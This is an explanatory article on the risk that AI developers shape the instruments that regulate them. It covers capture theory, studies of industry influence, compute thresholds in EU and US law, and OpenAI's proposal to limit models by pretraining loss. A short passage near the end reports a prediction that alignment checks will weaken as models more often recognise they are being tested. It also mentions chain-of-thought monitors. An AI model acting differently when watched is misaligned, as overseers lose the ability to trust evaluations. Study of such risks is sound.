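# Regulatory capture risk when AI developers design the instruments that govern them

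## What regulatory capture means and how a measuring instrument can cause it

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the industry it governs, or one part of that industry, at the public's expense. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, airlines, trucking and medicines, and much of what they described was political, including lobbying, campaign money and officials who hoped for a later job in the industry. Capture can also happen less visibly, through measurement. Safety rules usually depend on an instrument, meaning a measure, threshold, test, tool or standard that determines whom a rule covers or whether they comply. Whoever designs the instrument therefore writes part of the rule, often the part that legislators find hardest to check.

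The issue arises in artificial intelligence because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, build many of the instruments themselves. They devise tests for dangerous abilities, pay for audit software, sit on standards committees and propose the quantities a law might use to distinguish powerful models from ordinary ones. Some people worry that the firms will design instruments in their own favour, knowingly or not. Others reply that only developers have the models, data and experience to build an instrument that works, an argument that banks and aircraft makers made earlier. A third group would give the job to organisations that do not depend on developers for money, such as government institutes, universities and independent auditors.

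### Capture and how to prove it

The modern theory dates from 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries as a rule acquire their regulation and have it run mainly for their own benefit. The article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase. In his account, an industry can seek four things from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitute products, and fixed prices. He expected firms to prefer control of entry to cash, because newcomers would soon arrive to share a subsidy.

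One of Stigler's examples concerns a measuring rule, the limits on truck size and weight that every American state had by the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared the limits across 48 states and found that those for four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (trucks competed poorly over distance) and where the roads were good. These three factors accounted for about half the variation between states.

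The third of them, road quality, complicates the claim that the limits show capture. Heavy trucks break up bad roads, so a public-spirited legislature would also have set limits, in roughly the same pattern. Stigler was willing to infer the purpose of a regulation from its effects. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss think this makes capture far too easy to find. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they repeat a warning from the economist Roger Noll that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They also discuss an 1892 letter in which a corporate lawyer, Richard Olney, advised a railroad president to keep the new Interstate Commerce Commission because it would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows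 only that Olney predicted capture.

Their own definition is stricter. Capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To establish it, an investigator has to do three things:

- state what the public interest is, in a form that evidence or argument could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest;
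- show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

This is a high bar. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest among American cases, but they have doubts about the evidence even there. According to Stigler, the board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. They accept that requiring intent will cause investigators to miss some real cases, but judge that false accusations are currently the more common error.

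Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would do better with no rule or a completely new one, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces a rule's benefit without eliminating it. They suspect weak capture is common. The distinction matters for measuring instruments because a skewed test may still be much better than no test.

Of the conditions for capture, intent fits measuring instruments worst. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), by the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, describes a kind of capture that doesn't require it. American agencies must consider everything submitted about a proposed rule, and the law sets almost no limit on how much anyone can submit. Well-funded parties therefore send a great deal, much of it technical, and agency staff struggle to keep up. Public-interest groups, which must justify their spending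 to donors, find the proceedings too costly to follow and drop out, so the agency hears from only one side. Wagner calls this "information capture" and says that it can happen even when officials are determined to resist and when nobody on the industry side is trying to manipulate anything.

Wagner's concept concerns an excess of information. Writers on AI often use the same term for nearly the opposite problem, in which a regulator has too little evidence of its own and must rely on what the industry chooses to supply. Both conditions favour the party with the technical knowledge, and neither requires intent. If engineers at an AI company design a safety test around the tasks they know best, those their own product performs, the test will tend to miss dangers that arise elsewhere. A law that adopts the test will miss them too. Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, but the public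 is just as poorly protected whether or not the company intended the result. It therefore makes sense to ask about an instrument's effects first and about motives separately.

### Four choices inside an instrument

Designing any such instrument involves at least four decisions, and bias can enter at each. A hypothetical test of whether a chatbot would help someone make a poison illustrates these decisions.

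The designers first choose what to count. They might score the chatbot's answers to written exam questions, or they might watch a novice work with it for a week in a laboratory. The written exam costs less but misses much of what the laboratory study would catch. The Texas truck limit shows how much can depend on this choice. By counting railroad stations as well as pounds, the state turned a rule about loads into one about competition.

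Someone then has to set the score above which a model counts as dangerous. If models on the market score between 30 and 40 per cent, a threshold of 50 per cent restrains nobody today, while a threshold of 35 per cent puts new duties on some existing firms but not others. A small change in the threshold can be worth a lot of money to a company whose model scores close to it.

The third question is who measures. A developer that tests its own model decides how much effort to put into the test, which version to use and what to report. An outside tester can be more independent but still see less if the developer controls access.

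The last choice is who may revise the instrument. It is easy to overlook because it makes no difference on the day of adoption. But AI models change quickly, and a good test can become useless within a year or two. If only the developer can update the test, it effectively controls the other three choices too, because it can change them later, when fewer people are watching. Leaving updates solely to a legislature may keep the test in force long after it has stopped being useful.

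A reader can therefore learn fairly little from the name on an instrument. It is more useful to ask who built it, what it doesn't count, who gains from the omission, and who can change it.

### Leniency and entrenchment

"Favouring the industry" can mean two things. An instrument may be too easy on every firm it covers, which is leniency. Or it may burden smaller and newer firms more than it burdens the incumbents, the established market leaders, which is entrenchment. People who complain about capture often have only one of these in mind, and a remedy for one can make the other worse.

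Suppose a large developer has revenue of $10 billion a year, and a small one has revenue of $20 million and a profit of $2 million before audit costs. A law requires each to pass an annual audit that costs the same for every firm. An easy version of the audit costs $1 million and passes every model, including dangerous ones. The large firm spends 0.01 per cent of its revenue on it, while the small firm spends 5 per cent, which is half its profit. The government then replaces it with a strict version that costs $3 million and catches most dangerous models. This greatly reduces leniency but increases entrenchment, because the small firm now loses $1 million a year while the large one spends only 0.03 per cent of its revenue. Exempting small firms would remove the entrenchment, but any dangerous model they released would go unexamined.

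The arithmetic also explains why an incumbent might sincerely campaign for the stricter audit. If the small firm's customers are worth more than $3 million a year to the large firm, the large firm comes out ahead once its rival closes. A company that cared only about safety would support the same audit, so support for tough rules is weak evidence of either public spirit or bad faith.

Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that established companies bear the cost of proving a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators do. Peltzman similarly links the costs of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American banking reform that followed the financial crisis, to the exit of many smaller banks. He allows that such rules may do good on balance. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, an unequal burden like this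 is a reason to investigate capture but does not prove it.

Politics does not always favour the biggest firms. When the American government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent. Stigler considered this typical of industries with many firms, where small companies have more influence in politics than in the market. Few firms develop frontier AI, so the same pattern may not hold there.

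### What researchers have found in AI policy

The earliest systematic evidence comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which reports 17 interviews with AI policy specialists held in January and February 2024. The interviewees were two current or former congressional staff, five researchers, six people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and foundations, and four European or British experts. The team did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. It gave the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

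| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems, measures and default rules policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, social events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and partnerships that shape research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts about AI systems, or releasing the flattering ones | 9 |
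| Status | Deference to the expertise or social standing of industry figures | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored content, shared events, ties to journalists | 7 |

Wei and colleagues classify it as agenda-setting when companies decide how to measure safety or fairness. One interviewee, an AI ethics researcher, thought the measures in use were often misleading proxies for the harms in question. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with AI companies over technical detail to arguing with the military about its own statistics, because the other side knows the numbers better and can always produce more of them. Several interviewees also doubted the independence of private auditors and standards bodies. Wei and colleagues still don't want to exclude industry, because they regard its expertise as necessary. They recommend building up the government's own expertise and finding independent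 funding for auditors and think tanks.

Most of the experts feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to entrench themselves against competitors, and two of them played down that risk. One argued that AI companies were not yet making a profit on their products, a reason specific to early 2024. The other argued that billion-dollar training runs already keep small rivals out. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured.

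The interviews also show how hard it is to apply the first part of the Carpenter and Moss test in this field. When Wei and colleagues asked what AI regulation should achieve, they collected 14 goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. The sample was small and not random, so the counts are best read as a record of what informed outsiders worried about at the time.

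In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Two of the mechanisms directly concern instruments. In one, a consortium sets standards without involving the other people affected, and in the other, a dominant company dictates them alone. The two most frequent categories were attempts to shape public debate and knowledge, and evasion or strained reading of existing law.

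The list of mechanisms is more useful than the totals. Two annotators read each article separately and at first recorded exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100. They settled the rest by discussion. The totals also depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection and in 3 per cent of the 75 sampled from Reuters. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. A count of news stories would probably understate the role of instruments, since the wording of a technical standard seldom makes the news.

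The other study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), gathered 2,664 public comments that regulators received on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and extracted the sources each comment cited. The results mostly did not show firms swamping agencies with technical evidence, although Wagner's theory might suggest they would. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Businesses were also no more likely than others to cite their own work. Just 38 organisations, including 10 businesses and 13 civil society groups, produced 54.8 per cent of the self-citation.

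This is decent evidence against the worry that companies use the formal comment process itself to capture regulators, but not against other versions of the worry. Tran and colleagues counted citations, set aside supplementary attachments, and could not observe the telephone calls and meetings that Wagner also had in mind. They also could not test whether the citations influenced anybody. And a company that has already supplied the test or threshold on which a proposal rests has little need to cite sources in its comment.

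### The view that AI rules themselves invite capture

Other writers accept the danger of capture and conclude that governments should make fewer AI rules. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". The theory is named after two groups who welcomed laws against selling alcohol: Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally. In R Street's account, AI safety advocates are the Baptists. It accepts that they are mostly sincere but argues that their sincerity gives cover to incumbents who want to raise their rivals' costs. One method it mentions is to define the legal categories of AI developer so that the burden falls on other firms. Those definitions depend on what a measuring instrument counts and where its threshold is set.

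R Street thus fears entrenchment, whereas most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared leniency. R Street argues that leading firms have a motive to seek protection from competitors, because competition in AI is fierce and quality-adjusted prices have dropped by about 80 per cent since 2023. A motive falls short of the proof that Carpenter and Moss ask for, and R Street names no AI law that an incumbent obtained in this way. It would prefer private providers of rules and assurance to compete, as insurers and credit-rating agencies do, because they would lose business if their assurances proved worthless. Private organizations would still design the instruments, and the remedy works only if buyers of assurance prefer a strict provider to a cheap one.

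The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would go further and avoid most AI-specific law. Dickinson argues that laws written for a new technology tend to entrench incumbents, because large firms have concentrated interests and organise around them while the public does not. The older general law of contract, negligence and fraud can deal with most of what AI does. Relying on it would remove much of the problem, because a court hearing a negligence claim does not need a threshold fixed in advance, so developers would have none to design. But courts mostly act after somebody has been hurt, and a government that wants to act earlier will need some way to decide which models to examine.

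## Counting training compute to decide which developers are regulated

Laws in the European Union and California, and the main federal bills in the US Congress, all use training compute to decide in advance which AI models need scrutiny. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and more compute has generally meant a more capable model. Legislators and officials set the thresholds, but developers contributed to the case for regulation and to the rules for counting compute.

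### Estimating the total

A language model learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers inside the model) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. This gives an approximate formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

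That is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and well under half the American one of 10²⁶. European law presumes that a model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", so the developer must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. In California the same model doesn't count as a frontier model. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

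The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also allow developers to estimate training compute from their hardware use. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, at half their peak of 989 trillion operations a second, come to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

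Either way, the developer does the measuring. The forum post *FLOP around and find out* notes that today's thresholds rely entirely on developers' own reports. The European Commission asks companies for their best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ could have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, and still be within the margin. Some allowance is sensible, because companies have to make the estimate before training ends. But when a model is close to the threshold, the margin leaves it largely to the company to decide whether it is regulated.

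### Where the thresholds came from

In the summer of 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) called for safety standards, registration and reporting duties for the most capable models, and a way to enforce them. Most of the organisations behind it were universities, research institutes and think tanks, but its 24 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. That October, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

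The sequence of events shows that developers' employees helped make the case for treating "frontier" models as a separate class, but not that they chose the threshold. The threshold did suit developers, since by most outside estimates no existing model had reached 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed the order. EU negotiators set a threshold ten times lower when they agreed on the AI Act that December.

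California returned to a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier developers' safety practices, and added a revenue test. Any company that trains a model above that threshold has some duties, but the heavier ones apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

The federal drafts of 2026 also keep the 10²⁶ threshold and differ mainly on revenue. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, its definitions largely match those in the state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft's binding requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

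Obernolte then introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives in July, and the House referred it to committee. It has three tiers:

- A frontier developer is any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.
- A large frontier developer has also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years.
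- A very large one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

Only companies in the top tier must hire an independent verification organisation, a private body that the government licenses to check their safeguards. Because a company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test, a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing would stay in the bottom tier however powerful its models became.

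### What counts as training

The formula covers one training run, but developers also abandon runs, train on text that other models have written and retrain finished models. Somebody has to decide which of this work counts toward the total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, recommends one set of rules in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The European Commission's guidelines contain the other.

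The industry and Commission methods both count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and ignore calculations that a computer repeats only to save memory. Both also add up the compute behind models that a developer merges into one. This overlap might reflect industry influence on the Commission, but ordinary engineering practice would explain it just as well.

A hypothetical example shows how much the remaining choices matter. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold. Each row of the table adds one more piece of work.

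| Further compute | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Total if counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 × 10²⁴ on repeated calculations to save memory | Left out | Left out | 1.20 × 10²⁵ |
| 2.0 × 10²⁴ on a version the developer abandons | Left out | Left out if only lessons for the staff remain | 1.10 × 10²⁵ |
| 1.6 × 10²⁴ for a larger model to write private training text | Not addressed | Counted | 1.06 × 10²⁵ |
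| 3.8 × 10²⁵ spent earlier on training that larger model | Not addressed | Left out | 4.70 × 10²⁵ |

Any one of these rows would put the model over the European threshold. Under the Commission's rules only the third does.

That third row concerns synthetic data. Generating text takes only the prediction step, about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 400-billion-parameter model that writes 2 trillion tokens uses 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer keeps only the best tenth for training, the European Commission still counts the compute used for all of it, because the developer could not have picked out the good text without producing the rest. Counting only the compute for the text it kept would leave the model under the threshold, at about 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Publishing the text would also leave the model under the threshold, because the Commission exempts synthetic data that anyone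 can obtain, reasoning that a developer may be unable to tell it from other public data.

The last row is an example of distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, even though much of the smaller model's skill comes from it. It also leaves out the compute used to train reward models, which score a model's answers during later training.

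Further training can push a model over the compute threshold after its release, because the Commission treats everything the original developer does after the start of the main training run as work on the same model. The Frontier Model Forum proposes that developers report only the best version of each underlying model in a given period, such as six months, and one way it suggests of choosing that version is the developer's own overall judgement. A version that is worse overall could still be more dangerous in one field, such as biology, and the developer would not have to report it.

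When a company modifies another developer's model, the Commission normally holds it responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Another company could therefore use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to improve the model without taking on a developer's duties, even though a new model trained with that much compute would exceed the EU threshold. The Commission calls the one-third threshold indicative and expects few modifications to reach it at present.

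The *FRONTIER Act* has only one sentence on counting training compute. It includes compute from the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, but doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation. If the bill became law in this form, developers would have to decide for themselves how to count those two or use existing guidance, and the Forum's is the most obvious American source.

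### The dispute over fixed thresholds

The best-known critique of this approach is Sara Hooker's *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). At the time, Hooker ran the research lab at Cohere, a smaller developer, and had co-written the 2023 white paper. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her central claim, that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so a threshold that a legislature sets today will miss dangerous models later. Hooker concluded that hard-coded thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk.

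Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter. Compute correlates with capability and is easy to quantify, so a regulator can use it to choose which models to examine more closely and test. They agree that compute is not enough by itself, and they think it is a mistake to ask whether capability thresholds would be better, because a regulator can use both. They also see promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the raw count for progress in algorithms.

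Both sides accept that compute is an imperfect proxy. In practice, they disagree about how much harm a missed model does, which depends on whether the regulator can correct the mistake. In the EU, the European Commission may designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. A developer above the threshold may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it cannot obtain an exemption by citing its safeguards. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent procedure for models below its threshold, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model under the bill, whatever it can do. Hooker's objection is therefore much stronger against the American drafts than against the European law.

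Developments since 2024 have mostly supported Hooker. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of data, made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now put far more compute into later stages. To build a reasoning model, for instance, they use reinforcement learning on problems that the model attempts many times. The Commission's rules include this compute in the total, but the simple formula misses it unless the developer counts it separately. Fine-tuning can also change what a model does, typically with less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pretraining, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes.

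None of these thresholds counts compute used at run time, when people use the model. A 405-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many to reason through 100,000 tokens before it answers. The longer attempt may solve a much harder problem, but it adds nothing to the training total. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra run-time compute could let a model below a threshold match models above it. A model of GPT-4's generation might make little use of 100,000 times its normal run-time compute, but the paper also reproduces results from one reasoning test in which performance kept rising across a 10,000-fold increase.

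Amending the thresholds to cover run-time compute would be hard. The developer knows how much compute it used in training, but run-time compute depends on what each customer asks the model to do, so the same model could be above the threshold on some days and below it on others. Measuring the finished model, for example by its loss (how badly it predicts unseen text), would avoid much of the accounting but would not capture run-time compute either.

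Fixed thresholds also cover a growing number of models that are no longer unusual. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 81 would exceed 10²⁶. A regulator with a fixed budget would then have to divide its attention among dozens of ordinary models, while a few small but capable ones fell below the threshold.

### Who gains from the threshold

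The argument that compute thresholds entrench incumbents looks weak for the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. On the Commission's assumptions about the H100, a training run of that size takes about 56 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the final run would cost roughly $112 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Most companies that can afford this are incumbents, so the burden reaches them first. The rule therefore does not fit the R Street Institute's worry that incumbents will define the legal categories so that the burden falls on other firms.

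The European threshold is a less clear case. On the same assumptions, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $11 million. A well-funded newcomer can afford that, and more companies will be able to each year as chips get cheaper. France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms, the news service MLex reported (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). This is the most direct attempt to move a compute threshold for commercial reasons, and it was meant to help challengers to the American market leaders.

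Some experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision, so commercial interest was not the only argument for one. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation. It listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April it still had not committed to an update, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

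Even a high threshold imposes a cost on a smaller company just as it tries to join the leaders. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's proposed federal framework to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier tier. OpenAI promised not to lock today's industry structure into law, but its proposal left the threshold undefined. Khan concludes that nobody can tell whether the proposal would protect newcomers or entrench incumbents until it specifies the threshold and who pays for compliance.

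The compute left out of the count is better evidence of leniency. The largest developers run the most experiments and own the strongest models to distil from, and both sets of rules leave out abandoned experiments. The Commission also leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. A leading company can therefore sell a small distilled model that falls below the threshold. The company is still regulated because its flagship models remain above the threshold, but the safety framework that the FRONTIER Act requires has to cover only its frontier models. A smaller company that distils someone else's model may gain more, since it could stay outside the rules altogether. Leaving out run-time compute favours whoever owns the most chips, usually the largest firms.

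None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. There is no sign that developers moved either threshold away from a figure the public would have preferred, and the Frontier Model Forum says it would rather have thresholds based on capabilities. Its silence on distillation and synthetic data suited its members, but that alone is poor evidence of intent.

The provision for revising the American threshold deserves more suspicion than the number itself. Under the *FRONTIER Act*, a Commerce Department official must review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years, and may raise them but not lower them. This protects small companies as training becomes cheaper, and so guards against entrenchment. But only Congress could lower the thresholds to cover dangerous models that need less compute than before, while each review would give any company just above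 a threshold an occasion to argue for raising it.

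## OpenAI's proposal to cap AI models by how well they predict text

Training compute measures what goes into a model, and developers now get much more capability from the same amount. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that some of these models advanced the frontier. None of them would count as a frontier model under the American threshold.

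Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring the result instead, using a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts unseen text. He wants the leading developers to agree not to go below a set loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. No law would enforce this agreement, but a legislature that later wanted a cap might well start from the measure the industry already used.

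### From a guessed word to a loss score

Given a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A tester scores the model by looking up the probability it assigned to the token that actually followed. Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* using the sentence "I really like chocolate".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model reads "I" and gives "really" a probability of 0.10. After "I really" it gives "like" 0.50, and after "I really like" it gives "chocolate" 0.05. The tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, which is large for a bad guess and close to zero for a good one. Here the results are 2.30, 0.69 and 3.00. Their average, about 2.0, is the loss. For a text of N tokens:

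loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of each correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

The perplexity in this example is about 7.4, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among seven or eight equally likely words. OpenAI reports loss as "log-perplexity". Perplexity and loss can each be calculated from the other, and lower is better for both.

Loss also measures how well a model can compress text. A program that stores text can use short codes for tokens the model rates as likely and long codes for unlikely ones, so a better predictor produces a smaller file. Each token takes about 1.4 bits at a loss of 0.99 and about 1.1 bits at 0.76. The central argument of *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) is that training a model to compress better produces most of its intelligence, and that the other methods in use mainly put that intelligence to use.

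The test text has to be new to the model, or the score will reflect memorization. OpenAI uses code from its own private codebase. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on an earlier OpenAI model, quotes a speaker who calls the internal codebase "a very good held out" because it is not on the internet. Because the codebase is private, no one outside the company can repeat the test.

### The limit that OpenAI proposed

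Pachocki published the post on 22 November 2026. The nonprofit evaluator METR had estimated that AI was largely responsible for doubling the pace of AI research at Anthropic. Two days before the post, news came that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased model. As Kahn (2026) recounts in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, many researchers feared that AI systems would soon build their own successors, and calls for a coordinated slowdown grew more urgent. It was unclear, however, how to reach agreement on one.

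With the post, OpenAI released the losses of 13 of its models. The table shows three of these losses and the range that Pachocki expects to matter next. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) also lists the three losses. The last two columns are calculated from the loss. The typical probability is a geometric average because the loss is an average of logarithms.

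| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A recent model that produced groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Pachocki's window for further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the newer rate continued, a developer whose model has a loss of 0.76 would enter Pachocki's window in about five months. Pachocki does not claim to know what models in that window will be able to do.

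Under the proposal, developers would agree on how to evaluate such models and what to disclose about them. They would also adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise to cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The post predicts that the main existing methods of checking a model's alignment will work less well as loss falls, partly because models will more often recognise that they are being tested.

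Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. The post does concede four weaknesses, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- Scores from different companies are hard to compare.
- A loss figure does not correspond to any particular danger that a developer could act on.
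- The measure leaves out whatever a developer gains after pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor, meaning the lowest loss that any model could reach.

It is hard to choose a number for the cap because loss has not been linked to specific dangers. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Setting the cap at 0.70 would therefore mean guessing that the dangerous abilities appear below 0.70 and not at 0.74.

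OpenAI's leaders took up the idea quickly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, noted that the labs had already agreed under the White House Accords to establish safety standards, and thought that discussing perplexity could further that aim. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay that described perplexity as the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports the essay's two principles, which are that limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that a developer should have to show that its safeguards are adequate before it passes each limit.

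Altman and Brockman also did not say what the first limit would be, who would check the scores or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. They did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. OpenAI has made only one of the four choices in designing an instrument, which is what to count. The other three (the threshold, the measurer and the procedure for revision) could determine whether the cap restrains anyone.

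### Where loss and ability come apart

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called the disclosure valuable, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, which a complete scheme would have to address.

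The most basic objection is that loss reflects only pretraining, not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Kaplan illustrated this by comparing the losses of OpenAI's own models with their scores on an index of general ability that Anthropic maintains. The losses below come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary on a Japanese site whose articles Anthropic's Claude writes. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the same index scores for o1, o3 and GPT-4.5.

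| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

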